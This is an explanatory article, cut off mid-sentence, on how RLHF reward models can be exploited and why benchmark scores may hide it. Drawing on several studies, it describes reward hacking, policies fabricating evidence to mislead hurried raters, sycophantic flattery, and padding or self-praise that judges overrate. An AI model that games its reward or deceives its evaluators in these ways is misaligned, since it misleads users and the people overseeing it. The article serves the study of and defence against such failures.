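# Why downstream task scores can hide reward model failures

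## Reward models, checkable tasks and what a benchmark can see

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is a prediction of how much people would like the answer. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots because a training run produces far more answers than people could read and grade. Training adjusts the chatbot, called the *policy* in reinforcement learning, so that its answers get higher scores.

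Developers then usually report *downstream scores*, which are the trained policy's results on benchmarks, not the reward it earned during training. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and many popular ones consist of math problems, coding tasks or multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. But a policy can raise its reward without giving better answers. If training improves a policy's math but also teaches it to earn more reward with worse advice, its math score will rise without reflecting the decline in its advice.

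### How preferences become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older of the two main training methods. Its standard version comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.

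Next came the preferences. On a set of some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair records which answer a person preferred. The team trained the reward model on those pairs by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other, $r$ the reward model's output, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. If two answers get the same score, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the first is 50%. If the first scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. The scores only predict these preferences, so they reflect truth or usefulness only as far as those qualities influenced the contractors' rankings.

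In the last step the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of answers that beat the forecast of a second learned network, in small capped steps. They also subtracted a penalty, so that the policy maximized

$$r(x,y)-\beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

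The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty makes sense because the reward model learned mostly from rankings of the starting model's answers, so its predictions are less reliable for very different text. Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way to use a reward model. It draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's weights.

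*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes developers repeating the cycle in production, updating the preference data, reward models and evaluation prompts as they go. Often an AI model replaces the contractors. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, used GPT-4o to rate answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The average rating determined which answer counted as preferred. The term RLHF, used loosely, covers this variant too.

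### What a program can check

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with such a program. A correct answer gets a fixed reward, 10 in the Tulu runs, and a wrong one gets zero. The roughly 30,000 training prompts were math problems with known results and instructions with constraints that code can test.

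RLVR has since become the dominant way to train reasoning, according to *PaperGym* (2026). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for RLVR, drops PPO's second network and instead compares several answers to the same prompt (*DéjàQ*, 2026).

*Verifiable tasks* are those whose answers can be checked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists math, code with unit tests, formal proofs, factual lookups and games. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends program-checked rewards wherever a developer can get them, but concedes that they mostly don't cover open-ended helpfulness. Advice, honesty and tone are *unverifiable domains*, where a learned evaluator still grades responses.

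How reliable a program's check is depends on what it is meant to verify. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts the absence of reward model error as RLVR's key advantage and names one remaining failure, an answer that passes the check without being right, such as code that exploits weak tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, because a check on the final answer ignores the steps before it. A lucky guess with an invented derivation therefore gets the same reward as a proof. Still, flattery can raise a reward model's score but doesn't affect the result of a unit test.

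Grading by *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt, falls between the two methods. A *judge*, a general language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade answers, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted sum becomes the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls such rewards "semi-verifiable". A language model decides each mark, even though the completed checklist looks like a program's output. Developers also use judges after training, to score finished models on chat benchmarks.

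### What people want, what raters approve, what the reward model pays

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people conflate when they talk about a model's "quality". $R^*$ is what we want, such as a program that works or an answer that is true. $R^{\text{human}}$ is what a human rater approves, usually in a hurry. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the reward the policy receives during training.

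Their programming task shows how the three can differ on a single answer. $R^*$ required a program to pass all of a problem's unit tests, 34 on average. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and in a pilot study they mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, so the researchers based $R^{\text{train}}$ on whether a program passed the two simplest tests. This training reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness. It was a fairly good model of the raters, and RLHF trains a reward model to predict approval. But a program can pass the two simplest tests and still fail the rest.

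Errors accumulate between what users want and what the trained policy does. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and they point out that the labelers were not the users who had written the prompts. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of new labelers with 70%. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". *Tulu 3* also warns that strong results on reward model benchmarks do not necessarily carry over to the policy that PPO trains.

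$R^*$ is usually too expensive to measure at scale, so experimenters often substitute a *reference evaluator*, a stronger or independent evaluator that they use only to check the policy. Many papers call this evaluator "gold", although it can also be wrong.

### Reward hacking, overseer exploitation, sycophancy

The *proxy reward* is the score that training raises, whether it comes from a reward model, a judge or a program. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In a well-known example, a boat in a video game kept circling to hit the same target for points.

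*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the term. It calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. If the policy may be any random mixture of behaviors, this holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant, meaning it rewards everything equally. There are useful exceptions when the set of possible policies is restricted, but they are little help for a language model with billions of adjustable weights, so the practical question is how far a given training run has gone wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sensibly limits the definition to proxies that were reasonable to begin with, so that a badly chosen goal doesn't count as a hacked one.

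*Overseer exploitation* is reward hacking that exploits the errors or biases of a human or machine evaluator, rather than a scoring rule as in the boat example. In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, the trained policy defended wrong answers with fabricated evidence, and hurried raters believed it.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests. Lambert quotes an April 2025 chat in which a user claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet". ChatGPT, after an update that OpenAI soon withdrew, replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Sycophancy becomes overseer exploitation when training rewards it. This happens easily because the people who supply preferences often like agreement.

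Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy does get better at the proxy, and its reward rises on fresh prompts too, but the thing developers cared about first improves and then declines. Scoring held-out prompts with the same reward model will therefore not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires a measure from outside the training loop, which for most published models is a set of downstream scores.

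### When a score would give the problem away

Suppose a policy has learned to flatter people who ask for advice. This will lower a benchmark score only if the benchmark includes requests on which the policy flatters (*coverage*), flattery loses points (*sensitivity*), and the grader is not also biased toward flattery (*independence*). These conditions come from reasoning about how scores work, and no experiment has established them as a law. The terms are only a way to ask the same questions about very different cases.

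Math benchmarks are weakest in coverage, because they test little of what people use language models for. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up only about 18% of what customers asked of their models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. Those customers were early programmers and hobbyists, but later data show a similar pattern. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80%, with programming a relatively small share. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists those three as the leading uses. Some requests for information have checkable answers, so the unverifiable share is below 80%, but it is still large.

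A benchmark with no requests for advice can still reveal a failure if the failure also hurts performance on the tasks it tests. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, policies that moved far from the starting model while training on grade-school math tended to score lower on average across all the benchmarks. An average score can reveal a general decline like this, but a policy that flatters its users may still be as good at arithmetic as before.

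A benchmark's sensitivity depends on its scoring rule. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which compares the answer with a key, and 40.7% used it alone. Only 17.1% used a language model as judge, and 13.0% used human ratings. If a policy picks the right letter on a four-option medical question and then adds a paragraph of false reassurance, it still gets full marks under exact matching.

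The multiple-choice format can hide weaknesses even in math. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) removed the options from multiple-choice questions in mathematics and engineering, so that models had to derive the answers themselves. OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1 to 62.9, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from 69.3 to 55.6. Some drop is natural, since writing an answer is harder than choosing one, but two models that had scored almost the same with the options were 7.3 points apart without them.

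An LLM judge may not meet the independence condition, which a program that compares two numbers meets automatically. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that when judges serve as reward models, policies may learn to exploit the judges' biases instead of writing better answers. If the developer then evaluates the policy with the same judge, or a similar one, the exploit looks like progress.

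Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, compared 18 models from six families on questions with known answers. They counted how often two models failed on the same question beyond what its difficulty would predict, giving more weight to easy questions, where shared failures are less likely to be coincidental. Models shared more failures than independent models would. When two models were more strongly dependent, one judging the other also tended to endorse its answers too readily, with a correlation of about 0.5. These results plausibly extend to matters of tone, but the study tested only questions with answer keys. A panel of judges has the same weakness. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), combining judges reduces their individual biases but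 leaves the ones they share, which the trained policy then inherits.

### A worked average

The numbers in this example are invented. Training raises a policy's math accuracy by 4 points. It also lowers the true quality of its chat answers by 12 points, because the policy has learned to write long, flattering replies that the reward model overrates. A judge with the same bias sees chat quality rise by 20. The developer publishes the average of four math-like tests and one judged chat test:

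$$\frac{4\times 4+20}{5}=+7.2$$

The people who use the model send it 70% chat requests and 30% math. For them the change is

$$0.7\times(-12)+0.3\times 4=-7.2$$

The two results match in size only because the numbers were picked that way. The developer can try to repair the average by weighting the tests by actual use or by changing the chat grader. A grader that only checks whether a reply contains the right fact shows no change, while an independent grader that assesses the whole reply shows the drop of 12.

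| Weighting | Judge shares the bias (chat +20) | Independent, checks facts only (chat 0) | Independent, grades whole reply (chat −12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests count equally | +7.2 | +3.2 | +0.8 |
| 70% chat, 30% math | +15.2 | +1.2 | −7.2 |

Only one of the six averages is negative. Weighting by use while keeping the biased judge makes the average more misleading, because the inflated score counts for more. Replacing the judge while keeping the old weights leaves a small gain, because the four math results outweigh the one bad chat result. With the independent grader of whole replies, the average turns negative once chat carries more than a quarter of the weight. As one of five equally weighted tests, it carries only a fifth.

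## What published RLHF reports measure

The developer in that example mixed four math-like tests with one chat test, and real reports can be more lopsided. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives results on 20 benchmarks, and only two of them, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, grade open-ended chat. But the team doesn't offer the other 18 as proof that its reward models worked. The last training stage added reward models to the program-checked rewards. The team says this stage brought marginal gains in math and code, and that the main improvements were in instruction-following and on the two chat benchmarks.

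The results table for a finished model consists mostly of tests with checkable answers, but the evidence for the RLHF step itself usually comes from chat answers graded by a person or a judge model. The complaint that developers use math scores to prove RLHF works is therefore about half right. How much the chat grades show about RLHF depends heavily on who or what assigned them.

### Six evaluation suites

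The table below compares six reports, including the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which is the oldest, and *DeepSeek-R1*. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained small models to reason at length before answering everyday requests, with a reward model scoring the answers. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an eight-stage Amazon training recipe that ends with RLHF. The other two reports propose remedies for reward hacking. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) targets padded answers, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, which keeps updating the reward model while the policy trains.

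| Report | Source of reward | Checkable benchmarks | Judged chat benchmarks | Human ratings | Evaluator other than the training reward | Honesty or sycophancy tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Reward model trained on contractors' rankings | Reading comprehension, translation, other public datasets | None | Main metric | Contractors, including some who supplied no training data | TruthfulQA, invented facts |
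| *DeepSeek-R1* | Programs; reward models for helpfulness and safety | Math, code, knowledge | AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard | None in the main results | GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | None; SimpleQA tests factual recall |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Public reward model (Skywork) | Knowledge, instruction-following, math, puzzles | WildBench, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2, Creative Writing v3 | 50 prompts | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, people | None; PopQA tests factual recall |
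| Chang and colleagues | Programs and judges, then a Skywork reward model | Math, science, code, agent tasks | Arena-Hard v2 (two parts) | None | Claude Sonnet 4 | None |
| *ODIN* | Reward model with the length signal removed | BBH, MMLU, DROP | 300 open-ended prompts | Eight students | GPT-4, students | TruthfulQA |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward model updated during training | None in the main results | AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench, summaries | None in the main results | GPT-4 on MT-Bench | None |

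Every suite has some evaluator besides the training reward model, so all six teams could have noticed a crude exploit, such as answers that degenerate into one overrated phrase. An exploit that judges also reward is harder to notice, and detecting it takes human ratings or a direct count of the suspicious habit. Ouyang and colleagues, Bhaskar and colleagues, and *ODIN* use at least one of these methods, but only Ouyang and colleagues made human ratings their main metric. Chang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues track the length of answers, which can catch padding but little else. None of the six lists a test for sycophancy. If a policy had learned a kind of flattery that human raters score as highly as the reward model does, probably none of these suites would have revealed it.

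The hand-picked sample consists of a founding report, two full recipes, a method paper and two proposed fixes, all with detailed descriptions of their evaluations. Papers about reward hacking are overrepresented, so the share among ordinary training reports is probably below half. But the sample includes no 2026 system cards from frontier labs, which may test for more.

### The alignment tax

In the early reports, academic benchmarks had a modest job. After RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public datasets, among them SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that developers pay for better behavior. To reduce it they added a term to the training objective:

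$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The pretraining term rewards the policy for predicting text like GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. Adding it recovered much of the lost benchmark performance, and labelers liked the answers as much as before.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic report that their training improved performance on almost all the language benchmarks they tried. It also combined well with specialized training in Python coding and summarization. RLHF therefore does not always lower benchmark scores, but both teams used the benchmarks to check whether training had damaged something. *ODIN* states explicitly that scores on open-ended prompts should rise while scores on BBH, MMLU, DROP and TruthfulQA should hold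 steady, because the abilities those benchmarks test come mostly from pretraining.

An unchanged math score is good evidence that training has not damaged math, but it is hardly evidence that chat has improved. Ouyang and colleagues illustrated the difference by fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions, and comparing the results with InstructGPT on prompts from real customers. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. Training on these easily scored tasks also produced a worse assistant than training on contractors' example answers.

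A more recent comparison, between two DeepSeek models, also shows that exam scores can favor the worse chatbot. Before R1, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which learned only from rewards that a program could compute. R1-Zero scored 88.1 on a set of Chinese math olympiad problems, against 78.8 for the finished R1, and 75.8 against 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares chat answers, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6. R1-Zero also tended to mix English and Chinese in one response.

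Checking whether a model has lost abilities can still expose a bad RLHF run. Chang and colleagues tried several sets of prompts for their last stage. Coding and instruction-following got noticeably worse with a public dataset they had not yet cleaned of broken examples. With another set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following declined. The team filtered the first set and abandoned the second. In the run they kept, the benchmarks they monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. This suggests that the run did little harm to math and instruction-following, but it doesn't show whether the run's 14-point gain in creative writing, as measured by a judge, reflects better writing.

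### From contractors to judges

The InstructGPT team measured success mainly by how often human labelers preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed baseline, using prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and marked specific faults, such as invented facts.

Two choices make this evaluation less circular than it might look, given that contractors' rankings had trained the reward model. First, the team hired a second group of labelers who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Second, the team told labelers to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A policy that had learned to give pleasing but untrue answers should score lower under the new instructions, at least where labelers noticed the errors.

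The team also checked truth more directly. On tasks where an answer should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues avoided calling this honesty, since that would require comparing what a model states with what it believes. The second group of labelers came from the same vendors as the first, so answers that fooled one group could well fool the other, just as answers fooled the hurried raters in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

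Because human evaluation is slow, Meta's team chose among candidate models for *Llama 2* (2023) using scores from its latest reward models, and had people check only the major versions. The reward models agreed well with human preferences overall, but the team acknowledged that they might be biased toward its own chatbot, so it also had GPT-4 compare the chatbot with ChatGPT. Llama 2-Chat's lead shrank, though it still won more than 60% of the time. Reporting the difference between the two results is useful because it gives a first idea of how much a lead depends on the evaluator, but it can't identify the cause. The policy may have exploited Meta's reward models, or GPT-4 may have been biased toward ChatGPT, a related model.

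The helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* learns from the preferences of an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared two answers to each request. DeepSeek-V3 judged every pair four times with the answers in random order, and the team kept the roughly 66,000 pairs whose average score difference exceeded one point. The team also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar across the dataset. These are sensible precautions against known judge biases, but the comparisons used the prompt format of Arena-Hard, one of the two chat benchmarks on which the team later reported success.

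| Benchmark | Before the last stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

A version of GPT-4 graded Arena-Hard, while a different model supplied the reward. Even so, some of the gain may come from learning what scores well under that prompt format. AlpacaEval doesn't have that link to the reward, and its score rose even more, which suggests the format can't explain the whole gain. But both benchmarks use language models as judges, so the table can't distinguish better answers from answers that the judges merely rate higher. The developers used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because they had seen reward rise while coding scores fell when such training ran longer.

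Some of these differences are hard to see because reports use the word "downstream" for different kinds of results. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the best test of a reward model as running the whole RLHF pipeline and examining the resulting policy. Because that is too expensive to do routinely, they built a cheaper set of 12 metrics across 12 domains and tested which ones predicted the outcome, as measured by people's votes on a large crowdsourcing platform. Their "downstream" results are therefore human preferences, with all their weaknesses, while other reports may use the word for scores on an algebra test.

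### A held-out curve from the same reward model

The RLHF stage in *Rufus-Air* used 75,815 prompts and a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Chang and colleagues plotted the reward on these prompts during training and, every five steps, the reward on prompts from Arena-Hard v2. They call the second curve an external diagnostic, but only its prompts are external. The team states that the scores on both curves come from the Skywork model, whose reward training was optimizing.

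Such a curve can reveal ordinary overfitting, because an overfit policy's reward would stay flat on the new prompts. It can't reveal the over-optimization that Lambert contrasts with overfitting, because a policy that opens each answer with a phrase the reward model overrates will get inflated rewards on Arena-Hard prompts too.

A second reward model helps somewhat more. Bai and colleagues tried this in 2022, training one on separate preference data. Chang and colleagues instead used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge answers on Arena-Hard v2. During the RLHF stage, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. This is better evidence than the reward curve because the judge comes from another developer and was not used in that stage's reward. However, the team did not have a second judge grade the same answers.

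The RLHF stage was meant to make answers concise, helpful and harmless. The report tracks length, and Arena-Hard covers some of what people mean by helpfulness. None of the report's benchmarks test for harmful answers, even though the team says it added RLHF partly because earlier stages lacked such checks. The main protection against reward hacking is the order of training. Stages with rewards that are harder to exploit come first and RLHF comes last, so the policy spends less time optimizing a reward it could exploit. This may well reduce the damage from reward hacking, but it doesn't show how much damage occurred.

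### Habits that rose with the scores

Bhaskar and colleagues looked for exploitation in their own policies, which most training reports don't do. They tested whether a model that reasons before it answers is more prone to reward hacking than one that answers directly. In the first of two experiments, they planted an exploit by adding 6.81 (half a standard deviation) to the reward of any answer that contained the word "absolutely". They then trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with reasoning and one without, and counted how many answers included the word.

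| Training step | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning model found the loophole sooner, but the difference was gone by step 100. If the team had stopped at step 70, the direct model would have looked much more robust than it was.

The second experiment used the ordinary reward model with nothing planted in it. The team ran each policy on prompts from AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench before and after reinforcement learning, and measured habits that chatbot users often complain about. These included ending a response by inviting another request, such as offering to explain a few more ways to do something, and self-praise, such as opening an answer by calling it comprehensive.

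| Change during reinforcement learning | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Answers with a fishing last line (percentage points) | +17.6 | +23.2 |
| Answers with self-praise (percentage points) | +11.4 | +21.7 |

Both policies wrote longer answers. The direct model used more bullet points, and the reasoning model picked up more of the subtler habits. Over the same training, the reasoning model's score on WildBench rose from −1.6 to 38.1, on a scale from −100 to 100, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 29.7% to 52.3%. So the judges gave far higher scores on the same prompts where self-praise had become much more common.

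The result shows that scores on these benchmarks can rise a lot while habits that the team itself regards as signs of reward hacking also become much more common. It doesn't prove that self-praise raised the scores. Removing the self-praise and grading the answers again would have helped test this. The answers may have improved in other ways that outweighed the self-praise, and some requests do call for a longer answer with bullet points.

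The human evaluation was too small to settle the question either. In a blind comparison on 50 WildBench prompts, the trained reasoning model beat the trained direct model 62% of the time. Both were trained with the same reward model, so comparing them can't show effects that training had on both. The comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from outside the experiment, is more informative. Llama beat the direct model 60% of the time, although the judge had scored the direct model well ahead on the full WildBench, 33.2 to 16.3. With 50 prompts, a 60% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%, so people may have had no real preference, but their choices did not support the lead that the judge had found.

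Bhaskar and colleagues found that reinforcement learning lowered scores on IFEval, which gives a model instructions such as avoiding commas and uses a program to check compliance. The reasoning model's score fell from 56.0 to 36.4, and the direct model's fell from 50.5 to 36.8. The researchers attribute the drop to the reward model, which has trouble telling whether an answer follows such instructions. Scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 hard math problems, rose from 18.8 to 19.4 for the reasoning model and by more for the direct model. Judged chat scores also rose, so math and chat results alone would not have revealed the decline in instruction following.

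The paper also has a real example like the invented average in the previous section. When the team switched to a newer version of the Skywork reward model, the reasoning model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 42.1 to 42.6. Chat scores improved, and so did two of the three checkable tests. But the score on the third, a corrected set of general knowledge questions called MMLU-Redux, fell from 61.7 to 47.7, and gains elsewhere hid this drop in the average. The team concludes that a strong reward model can preserve performance outside chat, which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point loss on one of the suite's two knowledge tests.

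### What counts as a cure

Papers that propose remedies for reward hacking have to decide what would show that a remedy works. *ODIN* has the most specific answer, because it addresses one exploit. People often prefer longer answers, reward models pick up the preference, and policies respond with padding. The method gives the reward model two outputs, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length. Their sum has to predict which answer people preferred, and an additional penalty keeps the two apart:

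$$|\rho(r_Q,\text{length})|-\rho(r_L,\text{length})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimizing the expression pushes the quality score toward zero correlation with length and the length score toward perfect correlation with it. The team discards the length score during reinforcement learning.

The reward model's rank correlation with length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while its accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some length bias remained. When people had preferred the shorter of two answers, the new reward model picked it 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary one, but this was still below the 50% expected by chance.

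*ODIN* compared policies by their GPT-4 win scores at the same average length, so that a policy couldn't score higher just by writing more. Eight college students confirmed the result. They compared answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths and preferred the *ODIN* policies at every length, by a wider margin for longer answers.

*ODIN* also reports academic benchmarks, on which the two policies scored almost the same. At an average length of about 260 tokens, the *ODIN* policy scored 49.87 on MMLU and the policy with the ordinary reward model scored 49.96. The model had scored 49.81 before reinforcement learning. TruthfulQA scores favored *ODIN*, but only by about one point. The comparison probably understates the difference a badly padded policy would show, because the team had selected good checkpoints of matching length, though people and GPT-4 could still tell these two policies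 apart.

Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, addresses reward hacking in general. It aims to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes by giving it the policy's internal activations and retraining its final layers at every step. For each prompt, R2M trains the reward model to prefer the answer with the highest reward to the one with the lowest, without new human labels. This could in principle make reward hacking worse, since a successful exploit will often be the answer with the highest reward.

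The results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. On held-out preference data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% in one setup and 78.6% in another. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 28.4% under ordinary training to 34.5%. The answers also became shorter, which is decent evidence that padding does not explain the gain. The team also treats a higher reward, together with more movement away from the starting model, as a sign of effective training. This is less convincing, because an over-optimized policy would show both. The argument that R2M prevents exploitation therefore depends on the judged benchmarks, where a judge may share the reward model's weaknesses.

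Aggarwal and colleagues propose replacing the usual reward model with a language model that reasons before it compares answers. They argue that reward models that output only a number are easier to exploit, and they support the proposal with better results in math, physics and instruction-following. These gains could come from less exploitation or from more accurate grading of difficult answers. Accurate grading is a problem even in math. When the team examined 168 cases in which a popular rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer was correct, o3 was right 94% of the time. They therefore used o3 to grade their benchmark, so a math score may also depend on a model's judgment.

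## An experiment with a known better evaluator

Researchers who use a judge to test a remedy for reward hacking usually can't rule out that the judge shares the reward model's weaknesses. They can avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance which evaluator counts as right. They then train a weaker evaluator to imitate it, optimize a policy against the weaker one, and score the policy with both. Comparing the two scores lets them measure how much the weaker evaluator's errors have inflated the reward.

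### Human ratings that rose and fell

OpenAI had already seen such a gap with people as the better evaluator. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They varied the KL penalty to produce policies optimized to different degrees, then asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under stronger optimization, labelers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually their actual preference fell as the predicted preference rose.

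The worst policy used the same template for nearly every summary. For a post about a broken fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended with "pls halp". The paper notes that these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the post, so a test that only looked for the main fact might have passed them.

An automatic metric would not have helped much either. ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only by imitation. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

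### A gold model in place of people

Tracing this decline for many reward models would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. This gold model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as preferred. The team generated 100,000 comparisons, set aside 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy to reflect the fact that human preferences are too complex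 for a reward model to capture fully.

One prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With 10 answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Results on single prompts are noisy, so the team averaged over many.

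The averages follow simple curves. Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ be the policy's distance from the starting model, and set the starting model's gold reward to zero. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimization improves the answers, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the peak is at $d=5$. The table also includes an invented proxy reward that rises by 1 for each unit of distance. In the experiments the proxy reward also kept rising, though not quite in a straight line.

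| Distance $d$ | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

At $d=8$ the policy's proxy reward is four times as high as at $d=2$, but its answers are no better. At $d=10$ its answers are as bad as they were before optimization.

These coefficients keep the arithmetic simple. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so reaching $d=5$ would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.2 moves the peak to $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 answers, and halves its height. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterward. For reinforcement learning, the coefficients are different and the peak is at $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. The policy also moves much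 further from the starting model before reaching the peak.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, and both followed a bell curve, a constant share of every proxy gain would be real:

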